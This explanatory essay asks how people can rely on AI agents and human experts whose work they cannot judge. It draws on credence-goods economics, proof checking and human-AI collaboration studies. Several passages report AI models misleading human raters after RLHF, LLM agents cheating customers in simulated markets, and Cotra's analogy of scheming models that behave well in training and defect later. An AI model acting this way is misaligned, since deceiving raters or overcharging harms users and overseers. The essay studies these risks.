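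Specialists may accept a certificate even sooner in their own areas. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem in quantum information in 2016 and always meant to return to the full version. When OpenAI proved it, he presumed the proof was correct before looking at it, partly because there was "supposedly" a Lean version, as he wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. That was a reasonable first guess, but until someone inspects the certificate, there is only a report that the proof was checked.

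### Authors who can't explain their own results

When the person who submits a proof doesn't understand it, other people have to explain it. This worries the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum presented their method in 2008. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, written for the 2027 meeting, says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the area. People who submit such papers probably couldn't answer basic questions after a talk.

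The committee therefore limited each author to five submissions, made authors' names and papers public, and allowed everyone, including reviewers, to use language models. It also asked for a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require a human author to appear and present. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The video tests how well the author understands the theorem rather than whether the theorem is correct. It is a weaker test than an oral examination because nobody can interrupt a recording and the author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system had written.

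The previous two conferences had drawn about 800 submissions each, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027. The public list from STOC shows 1,665. If each paper had three reviewers and the 99 committee members did all the reviewing, each member would have about 50 papers to read, up from about 24. In practice, the committee recruits outside reviewers to help. Lean could do much of the correctness checking, but it could not determine which correct results deserve a talk.

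Unexplained results also delay other people's research. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and neighbouring fields, conducted in September and early October 2026. One respondent describes a project that had been stuck for several weeks because of an AI-generated paper on a closely related subject. The respondent needed to know what the paper had already proved but could not understand its main theorem, and none of its human authors could clarify much. Another respondent compares such a proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks in which every plank is solid, but someone who crosses it has never touched the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to be built there.

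A third respondent felt insulted when professors handed over AI-generated proofs to check, because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". The survey asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if the main creative task became "proof digestion", meaning all the work between formally checking a proof and making it generally understood, such as giving talks and writing survey articles and textbooks. Digestion takes years of training, so a field that relies on experts to digest AI's proofs has to keep training them. There may be fewer of these experts, since 69.9% of those who answered said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. The exact figure means little, because the survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, and Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check.

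### Work with no mechanical check

Most work can't be checked with a proof assistant like Lean. Nobody can formally prove that a research proposal is good, and its results may take months to arrive. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Their benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and nearly all the others did about as well as chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.

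Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so rankings of the models are unreliable.

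In the study by Baig and colleagues, ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. They had about six minutes for each proposal and then about four more to discuss it with a partner. Before the discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. After it, agreement was 49% across all preferences and 68% among those a researcher felt strongly confident about. Discussion therefore seems to have helped only where somebody was already fairly sure, which is a reason to doubt that debate will settle questions of this kind.

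The benchmark keeps only the clearest cases, in which a confident researcher scored two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On those cases, 77% is respectable, but nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A model that scored 77% would have shown that it could predict which proposals researchers prefer after a few minutes' reading. That would be useful to a busy supervisor, but researchers can agree on which proposal is better and still be wrong.

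### Checks that the agent learns to pass

Developers often train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the original model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This rewards answers that look right to the raters, whether or not they are right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised approval of the programs by 14.3 percentage points but hardly changed how many were correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models defended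 wrong answers with invented or selective evidence.

The programming task shows how this could happen. In a pilot study, the people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. To imitate them, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write less readable programs that passed the checkers' tests but failed on harder cases.

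The study's evidence now looks weak. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and object only to this demonstration. The size of the effect in properly run training is therefore still unknown, and the 2024 percentages should not be used to estimate it.

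There is reason to expect some effect, because an agent that can predict a check can produce wrong work that passes it. This is also why the principal tosses coins only after receiving the matrix. A checker who always tries the same two easy cases is like a principal who announces r in advance, and training is a very efficient way to fit a model's work to those cases. Random questions remain useful however long the agent practises, but people who judge an essay or a plan can't easily make their judgement random.

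Training can also make work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, rewarded a strong model for solving school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could verify. They also trained it to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the weaker model would learn to catch them. People checking the strong model's solutions under a time limit then became better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. However, the strong model was less accurate than when it was trained only to get the right answer.

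### What each method needs from the principal

None of these methods requires the principal to be able to do the work, but each requires something that the agent can't safely supply.

| Method | What the principal has to supply | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test | Coin tosses that the agent can't predict, and some arithmetic | Whether these were the right matrices to multiply |
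| Interactive proof | The task written out as a computation, and random questions | Whether that computation answers the real question |
| Debate | Two well-matched systems that don't collude, and sound judgement on the last disputed point | Flaws that neither system can find |
| Proof checker | A formal statement that means what the principal intends | Why the theorem is true and whether it matters |
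| Explanation by a human author | Enough knowledge to notice when the author is out of their depth | Whether the result is correct |
| Ratings by people or AI models | Raters whose judgement has a good record | Whether the work will succeed in practice |

Having several AI models check each other's work, as Schwartz did with his physics calculations, belongs in the same category as the ratings. Agreement between models is most useful when they make different mistakes, but Schwartz found errors that all three of his models had missed.

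The methods with the strongest guarantees require the least trust in the agent but the most precise description of the task, and writing that description can take as much expertise as reading the answer. A mathematician can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly, but the translator can't describe a good tax return that precisely. A program could check every sum on the form, and perhaps whether each deduction is within its legal limit. But whether the spare bedroom counts as an office depends on how the translator uses it and how a tax inspector would see it, so the translator has to take the accountant's word or ask another accountant.

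## How do people rely on experts whose work they cannot judge?

A second accountant helps only if the translator can tell which of the two is right, and the translator may never find out. Economists call a service like this a credence good, because buyers must take its quality on trust even after they have used it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a good that shoppers can judge by looking at it, and wine as one they can judge by drinking it. But a driver whose car runs well after a garage has replaced the engine may never learn that a small adjustment would have been enough.

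Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways an expert can exploit such a customer. Overtreatment is replacing an engine that needed only an adjustment, undertreatment is adjusting an engine that needed replacing, and overcharging is making the adjustment but billing for a new engine. Which of these tempts the expert depends on what the customer can observe. If customers can't see the repair but pay only when the car runs, a dishonest garage will overcharge, since fitting a new engine would cost money without raising the bill. A customer who asks for the old parts back can prevent this, but the garage may then replace parts that were fine.

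### Taxis, computers and teeth

Researchers have measured these abuses by posing as customers. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes an experiment in Athens in which five researchers took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes. They worked in groups of three, who left the same place for the same destination at almost the same time. One passenger only named the destination, in Greek. Another also said, in Greek, that they didn't know the city, and the third said both things in English. Each carried a GPS logger, which let the researchers reconstruct the route and calculate the correct fare. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), an early report on the project, explains that taxi fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so drivers would expect a Greek from another city to know the tariff but not the streets, and a foreigner to know neither.

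In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a survey of experiments, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) report that taxi passengers who admitted they didn't know the city were taken on detours about twice as long as those for passengers who seemed local. Drivers also overcharged 23% of the foreigners but only 6% of the Greeks. Overcharging added about three euros to the fare, while detours added less than one euro on average. Kerschbamer and Sutter concede that some drivers may have been more willing to cheat foreigners, regardless of what the foreigners knew. Still, most drivers charged the correct fare to people they would probably never see again.

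Experts also cheat more when someone else is paying. In a later experiment with 400 rides in Athens, drivers overcharged 20% of passengers who asked for a receipt and 37% of those who added that an employer would reimburse them, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) in *Credence goods in the literature*. Researchers in Austria disabled a memory module in computers, a fault that produces a clear error message, and took them to 61 repair shops. The average bill was €70 for customers who asked for an ordinary bill and €129 for those who said it was for their insurance. The university's IT department inspected the computers and found that about a third of the difference came from unnecessary parts and the rest from extra working time on the bill.

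A little knowledge may not protect customers. In a similar experiment in Germany, customers who offered the correct diagnosis paid about as much as those who offered none, while those who offered a wrong one paid twice as much.

In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one patient to 180 Swiss dentists with the same X-ray. The patient had slight decay in the enamel of a tooth. Under Swiss guidelines, this should not be filled, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed. Fifty of the 180 recommended fillings anyway, at an average price of 535 Swiss francs. Each of the fifty proposed between one and six fillings, and together they picked at least 13 different teeth. Some of this disagreement was probably honest error, which the experiment could not separate from greed. But money seems to have mattered too, because dentists with emptier schedules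 were more likely to recommend treatment. Each extra day the patient had to wait for an appointment lowered the probability by more than one percentage point.

### Separation, second opinions and licences

Darby and Karni suggested separating diagnosis from treatment. A doctor who prescribes a drug but doesn't sell it has no financial reason to prescribe too much. In a field experiment in China, doctors who expected a share of the drug sales wrote prescriptions that were 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones, while doctors who expected no share treated the two groups alike. But separation can waste effort, since a mechanic who has taken an engine apart to find the fault could often fix it on the spot. It can also lead to undertreatment. In a laboratory experiment, separating the two roles reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%, and the overall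 gain was not statistically significant.

Separating diagnosis from treatment should be easier with AI agents than with human experts, because a second agent can read the first one's notes in seconds. A company that charges for each task its agent performs has a reason to let the agent find more tasks. A customer could avoid this by asking another company's agent what needs doing. But separation removes only the motive to sell more work. If the diagnosing agent picked up an unwanted aim in training, separation won't remove it.

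Second opinions can also discourage careless diagnosis. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky in which customers keep asking experts until two of them agree. There are so many possible recommendations that two experts who guessed would almost never agree, so agreement shows that both diagnosed the problem carefully. Some carelessness always remains, because if every expert were diligent, nobody would pay for a second opinion, and the experts could then stop being diligent.

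Second opinions reduce overtreatment in laboratory experiments, but the prospect of one hardly affected the Swiss dentists. When the patient mentioned having uploaded the X-ray to a website where other dentists would give a diagnosis, 27% of the dentists recommended needless treatment, compared with 29% on the other visits. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Copies of one AI model do not give independent opinions. Two copies may make the same guess because they had the same training, so their agreement doesn't show that either did the work. Models from different companies are more independent, but they can also share blind spots, as Schwartz found.

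Licensing deals mainly with competence and does less to ensure effort or honesty. The state checks an expert's training before the expert takes customers, and can withdraw the licence later. Switzerland licenses its dentists, but more than a quarter of them still recommended needless fillings. In a study in India that Gottschalk and colleagues cite, private health providers without medical qualifications diagnosed and treated patients about as well as public providers did, because the private providers worked harder.

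An examination is also less informative about an AI model than about a person, because a model that passes the hard parts may still fail at easy ones. The developer can replace the model behind a product overnight, and the new one would need a new examination. But examiners can test the same model that customers will use, thousands of times, on jobs whose correct result they know. They could test an AI accountant the way the researchers in Athens tested taxi drivers, as long as the model can't tell an examiner from a customer.

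### Liability and reputation

Economists often study the effects of liability in an artificial market. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a standard version. Each customer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and solving it is worth 10 to them. A thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. Customers can also stay away and keep 1.6.

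If there are no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of their two prices. Customers who foresee this will pay at most 3 (prices are whole numbers), which leaves them 2 on average and the expert 1. Half of the problems remain unsolved. In theory, either of two rules would double the combined gain from 3 to 6:

- Liability obliges the expert to solve the problem. Competition then leads experts to charge everyone 5, which is just above their average cost of 4.
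- Verifiability lets the customer see which treatment they received, so the expert can't charge for the other one. Competition leads experts to charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the thorough one. They earn 1 either way and have no reason to choose the wrong one.

With people, only liability works well. Dulleck and colleagues tested such markets with 936 participants. With liability, 82% of possible trades took place, and buyers and sellers obtained 84% of the possible gains. With verifiability, they obtained 16%, slightly less than the 18% they obtained with no rules. A follow-up experiment suggested that sellers' motives explain this. Fewer than a quarter of the participants behaved as purely selfish sellers. Some were generous, which helped the market without rules, while others were envious or spiteful. A seller who earns the same from either treatment loses no money by mistreating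 a customer, so verifiability doesn't protect customers from spite.

Erlei and Meub filled the same market with copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. By default, the copies acting as experts tried to cheat whenever the rules allowed it. In single encounters, all customers entered the market when experts were liable, but most stayed away otherwise. Liability did not make the experts honest, though. In similar simulations for *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), AI experts under liability solved every problem, as they had to, but nearly all of them overcharged. Even experts told to maximise everyone's combined gain did so, because overcharging moves money between parties without changing the total. Only those told to avoid unequal outcomes charged honestly.

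The rules of these experiments prevented liable experts from leaving a problem unsolved. Real liability depends on someone proving the failure. A patient knows whether a headache has gone, but a court can't easily check. A car that breaks down a month after a repair may have broken down for another reason. An AI agent also has no money to pay damages and no career to lose, so liability has to fall on someone who has these things, such as the developer. A large developer can pay for a wrong tax return and has good reason to prevent more like it. It could not pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of damages is weakest for the most harmful failures.

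Reputation seems to help less than one might expect. When buyers in the laboratory could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but only in markets with neither liability nor verifiability. In the United States, a researcher took a car with several planted defects to garages on 91 visits, claiming on some to be moving away and on others to be looking for a regular mechanic. When posing as a potential regular customer, the researcher paid $37.70 for the diagnosis, compared with $59.75 as a one-time customer, but got no better diagnoses or repairs. The garages competed on the fee rather than on quality, which customers couldn't judge. About 80% of the visits ended with at least one planted defect undiscovered.

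In Erlei and Meub's simulations, reputation had no consistent effect. In practice, an AI agent's reputation belongs largely to its developer, which has millions of customers to lose. Those customers' combined experience provides a far larger record than any mechanic has, but it is useful only for judging the kinds of failure that customers notice.

A good record is also weak evidence of what an expert will do once the record no longer matters. Erlei and Meub's longer markets last 16 rounds. A selfish expert has no reason to protect a reputation in round 16, so customers should expect cheating then whatever happens in round 15. That removes the reason for honesty in round 15, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. People seldom reason this far, but any agent that is honest only because it expects more work loses its reason to be honest when it expects none.

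Since these safeguards are all imperfect, Kerschbamer and Sutter advise customers to pay more attention to experts' attitudes towards them, not just to their training. For AI agents, this may be the most effective remedy. When Erlei and Meub told their experts to care about equal outcomes or everyone's combined gain, dishonesty almost disappeared in single encounters, even without liability. But the researchers wrote those instructions themselves, while someone dealing with a company's AI agent usually can't see its instructions, much less what it learned in training.

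### A duty of loyalty

The law addresses motives more directly when a client depends on someone they can't supervise. Trustees, lawyers and company directors owe a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which means they must act in the client's interest and may not profit from their position without the client's informed consent. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case from 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have got the lease. If courts allowed such exceptions, trustees would have a reason not to try hard to renew a lease for the child.

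Under this rule, the client doesn't have to judge the work. A client who can't tell a good investment from a bad one may still find out that the adviser took a commission, and can claim it without proving any loss. Commissions matter a great deal where advisers have no such duty. In a study of life insurance in India, agents recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time and tended to favour products that paid them more. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite research suggesting that merely requiring advisers to disclose such conflicts can backfire, because advice may become more biased after disclosure while clients become less likely to reject it.

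Several proposals would extend the duty to AI. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Benthall and Shekman set out a procedure in which designers identify whom a system serves, work out what is in those people's interests, and build and audit the system accordingly. For example, an AI shopping agent could not steer its user towards shops that pay its developer. Deciding whom the system serves may be the hardest step, because the user, the company that offers the agent and the developer can all want different things. Critics of a similar proposal for social media companies objected that the companies' directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose profits depend on exploiting users' attention.

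In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt agrees that loyalty is one of the main problems AI agents raise. But Kolt doubts that the usual ways of securing it (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will be enough for agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to assign liability for the harm they cause.

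A fiduciary duty on developers seems well suited to hidden sponsorship, because there is a payment to discover and a company to sue. It helps much less when a model acquires an unintended aim in training, because no one has taken a commission and a court has no profit to confiscate.

### Amateurs facing experts

Governments faced these problems long before AI. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber observed that political masters are always amateurs compared with their trained officials. He thought this was true of parliaments and elected presidents as well as absolute monarchs. Frederick the Great's decrees against serfdom failed because Prussian officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret.

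Weber described how rulers set up councils of experts, so that the experts check each other and the ruler hears more than one view. He also described how parliaments can question officials and outside experts under oath, and he wanted the German parliament to have stronger powers to do so. Users can likewise make AI agents criticise each other's advice and ask them to explain themselves, and developers can keep records of what the agents did. But an oath works because a witness fears punishment for lying, and rival officials check each other to advance their own careers. An AI agent has neither motive unless its training supplies a substitute.

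After hearing two experts, the ruler must also choose between them. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when unable to assess the experts' claims directly: the arguments they make against each other, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past record.

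Arguments between experts help a novice less than they might seem to, because the novice mostly sees who answers more quickly and smoothly. Fluency is even weaker evidence with language models, which produce fluent answers whether or not those answers are right.

Goldman also warns against judging a claim by the number of experts who agree with it. Another expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Suppose a novice has no opinion on a yes-or-no question and two experts are each right 80% of the time. If they reach the same answer independently, it is about 94% likely to be right. If the second always repeats the first, it is still only 80% likely to be right, however many more experts do the same. Copies of a model are close to this second case.

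Qualified people can judge an AI by testing it, and novices can consult the results, though the tests are only as good as the testers' own knowledge. An AI's interests are harder to discover. A novice can find out who pays a human expert and how an AI developer earns its money, but the developer's sources of income do not show what aims the model has learned.

Goldman is most hopeful about judging experts by their past records. A novice can't follow the calculations behind an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse but can check whether the eclipse happens. AI systems make many predictions that can be checked this way, so users can track their accuracy with little effort. A program runs or crashes, and a weather forecast is right or wrong by the next evening. The method is slow for questions like whether a research programme is promising, and a record on one task can be a misleading guide to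 performance on another.

### The eight-year-old employer

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a principal who has almost none of this evidence. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth a trillion dollars and must hire an adult to run it, manage the fortune and make the decisions a parent would. The child has no trusted adult to ask and can't see CVs or check references, so can only judge candidates by devising an interview or a work trial.

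Three kinds of people apply. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants want to please the child now or follow the letter of the instructions, whatever happens later. Schemers want the company's money and power for their own purposes.

The child could ask each applicant to explain their strategy, but might then pick a sycophant whose terrible plan sounds good. If the child chose the applicant whose decisions were most like their own, the company would be run on an eight-year-old's judgement and would soon fail. The child could also let each applicant run the company for a while and see who does best, but a schemer would behave perfectly during the trial and change course after getting the job, like an expert who cheats only in the last round. The money may be gone before the child is old enough to understand what happened.

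In Cotra's analogy, the child stands for a person training a very capable AI model, and the trial stands for the training, which rewards whatever behaviour looks good to the trainer. All three kinds of model could do well in training. Cotra calls the analogy imperfect and notes that some researchers find it too anthropomorphic, because they expect AI models to act more like tools, or from habit, and not to pursue long-term goals.

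The child lacks nearly every remedy in this section. With no CVs or references, the child cannot check licences or reputations, and has no trusted adult to give an independent second opinion. The story mentions no court that could enforce a duty of loyalty or make a dishonest manager pay. A real child with a fortune would normally have trustees. They would owe the child the duty of loyalty that the trustee in *Keech v Sandford* broke, and a court could remove them.

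People who use AI today are better placed than the child in these respects. They have other experts, courts and records of how earlier models behaved. They can also run the same trial on a thousand copies of a model, or change one detail to see whether the behaviour changes, which no employer can do with an applicant. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky suggests that the child might learn to read the applicants' minds, limit the authority or knowledge of whoever gets the job, or have the applicants criticise each other until only simple facts remain to be checked. He was unsure how well any of these would work with AI. Pessimists doubt the last in particular, because if most of the applicants are schemers, they may do better by cooperating than by exposing one another.

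Patients can't judge a surgeon's work, but other surgeons can, and hospitals, insurers and courts rely on what those surgeons say. If an AI system were better than every human surgeon, people could still count how many of its patients recovered, but they would have to ask another AI system whether a particular patient had needed the operation.

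## Does working together give better results than handing the task over?

A principal who can't judge finished work might hope to get a better result by taking part in it. A patient can't help with the surgery, but someone using an AI system can discuss a diagnosis with it or correct its draft. Whether the result is better than the AI's work alone depends largely on whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

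*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, an AI system performed alone, and the two performed together. Because the experiments used different scoring systems, the paper expressed every difference in standard deviations. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

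On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners alone by 0.23. The second result depended on which partner was stronger. When the person was stronger, the pair did better than the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

The type of task also mattered. The pairs lost 0.27 on tasks with a fixed set of options, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, which produced about 85% of the results. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but this gain rests on only 34 results and could be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes much routine filling-in, which an AI can do while the person supplies the idea.

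Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, such as programs that sort images into categories. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October 2026 with 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 and trailed the better partner by 0.35. Only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison, and leaving out the most unusual of them reduces the loss to 0.20, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it provides little evidence about the newest models.

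The update is itself an example of offloading. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on another company's model did the same, and agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep. It found no incorrect figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

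Both reviews compare the pair with the better partner alone, which is a demanding standard. A principal who doesn't know in advance which partner is better may choose the wrong one. Working together can then be a sensible hedge, even if it does worse on average than the better partner would have done alone.

### When to overrule a stronger partner

Suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A person reviews the answers and changes 20 of them, correcting five wrong ones but making 15 right ones wrong. The pair scores 90 + 5 − 15 = 80.

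The person in this example is better than chance at spotting the AI's errors. Someone who overruled 20 answers at random would catch only two errors on average, and the pair would score 74. But catching two and a half times as many isn't enough, because overruling raises the score only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks. Such cases get harder to pick as the AI improves. If it answers 99 questions correctly, a reviewer who overrules two answers can at best break even, and the score rises only if the reviewer overrules the one wrong answer and nothing else.

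Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone, they were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The AI was right 73% of the time, and people who saw its answers were right 69% of the time. In another, people identified birds in photographs. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people who saw its answers were right 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

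That would explain the reversal, though the experiments can't confirm it. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, so it contains little evidence about other arrangements.

Designers have tried showing people the AI's confidence or its reasons to help them decide when to overrule it. The 2024 review found no significant benefit from either. In the 2026 update, AI systems that gave explanations improved people's performance more than those that didn't. But Vaccaro and colleagues looked at many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

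### Letting the AI decide who does what

A person can do some cases and leave the rest to the AI instead of reviewing every answer. Either the person or the AI then has to decide who handles each case. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared people who made this decision with an AI that made it.

The task was to say what 100 photographs showed, with ten possible answers for each. The AI was an image classifier from Google. One group of people worked alone. A second group could answer each question or press a button to delegate it to the AI, and earned the same for a correct answer either way. In the third arrangement, the AI delegated a photograph to a person whenever its confidence fell below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. The working-paper version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*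 (2019), gives the results:

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

People who delegated did worse than the AI alone, and their small improvement over people working alone could have been chance. The AI gained ten points by delegating to people who were worse than it was overall. This worked because its confidence was a good guide to its errors. Its average confidence was 76.9%, and it was right 77% of the time. The people only had to be better than the AI on the photographs it was unsure about. Of the 146 pairs in which the AI delegated to a person, only three did worse than the AI alone.

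The people who could delegate were willing to use the AI. In a second experiment, the researchers taught some of them to answer only if certain and otherwise delegate. They followed this rule, and the share of photographs they delegated rose from 13% to 34%. But their accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, which was no better than if they had delegated everything.

People delegated poorly because they were bad at judging which of the harder photographs they would get wrong. Among easy photographs, they were less confident about the more difficult ones. But among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could identify, their confidence was unrelated to difficulty. So they kept some they were likely to get wrong and delegated others they could have identified. Fügener and colleagues say they lacked metaknowledge, or knowledge of their own capabilities. In a later experiment, showing people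 the correct answer after every photograph didn't improve their delegation.

Some features of the experiment favoured the AI. The researchers calculated the 87% afterwards, by combining the AI's answers with those of people who had classified all 100 photographs. The AI had also been trained on this kind of image. When the researchers blurred the photographs to make the task harder for the AI, its accuracy fell to 54%. People alone scored 48%, but delegating to them could still raise the AI's score to about 63%. Delegation works only if the AI reports its confidence honestly, however.

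The two partners' abilities were also fairly close. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, found that limited human time in image classification was best used when the AI did the easy cases alone, people did the hard ones alone, and both worked on those where they were about equally good. This division makes sense when people are better at the hard cases. A principal whose agent is better at those too would have to look for other parts of the job to do.

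Dividing up the work seems promising. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. In the 2026 update, pairs that divided the work did better than other pairs, relative both to people alone and to the better partner. *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles* describes a simple case in which a language model sorts articles for a review of cancer trials and people validate its work. This cut the number of articles people had to label by about 80% while keeping accuracy high.

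### Doctors and AI

In medicine, people and AI can also work separately and combine their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups containing both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI tended to make different errors, which cancelled out.

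A simplified example shows how weaker partners can help in this way. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses, two doctors are each right about 80%, and all three make their errors independently. If one doctor overruled the AI whenever they disagreed, the pair would be right only 80% of the time. If all three vote, neither doctor has to know when to overrule the AI, because it is outvoted only when both disagree with it. This happens in ten of every 100 cases on average. The doctors are right in 6.4 of those cases and wrong in 3.6, so voting raises accuracy from the AI's 90% to 92.8%.

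The gain depends on the doctors reaching their own conclusions. If they see the AI's answer first, they may repeat its errors. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) cites a study by Fügener and others in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced the knowledge that only they could contribute. Small groups still benefited, but larger ones could do worse.

There is less evidence on doctors who use language models as they work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that met their criteria. In the two that scored decisions about diagnosis and treatment, clinicians with a model scored about 5 percentage points higher than clinicians without one. But the effect varied so much that in a new setting, clinicians with a model could plausibly score anywhere from 32 points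 lower to 41 points higher. The models saved no time overall. They improved the quality of documents, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician didn't always improve the results.

In software and AI research, OpenAI's figures on how often people stepped in to help its agents are weaker evidence than a trial, because some of those agents might have succeeded without help.

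### How long chess players could add something

Chess offers the longest record of people working with machines that had become better than they were. In 1998, after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player could consult a program. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, he recalled that in 2003 he could only tie matches against two programs running on commercially available servers.

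From 2005 to 2008, eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments let players use any computers they liked. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won one in 2005. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, a post on Chess.com, credits them with knowing what to ask their machines and when to override them. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone.

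*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 of these teams' tournament performances with about the same number by computers playing alone in the same years. It used Stockfish 4, a stronger program released in 2013, to evaluate the moves. The teams chose the same moves as Stockfish more often than the computers did, and took 85 of the top 100 places on this measure. But when ranked by the average size of their errors, they took slightly less than half of the top places. So the teams probably had an advantage, though even their best performances didn't show it clearly on every measure.

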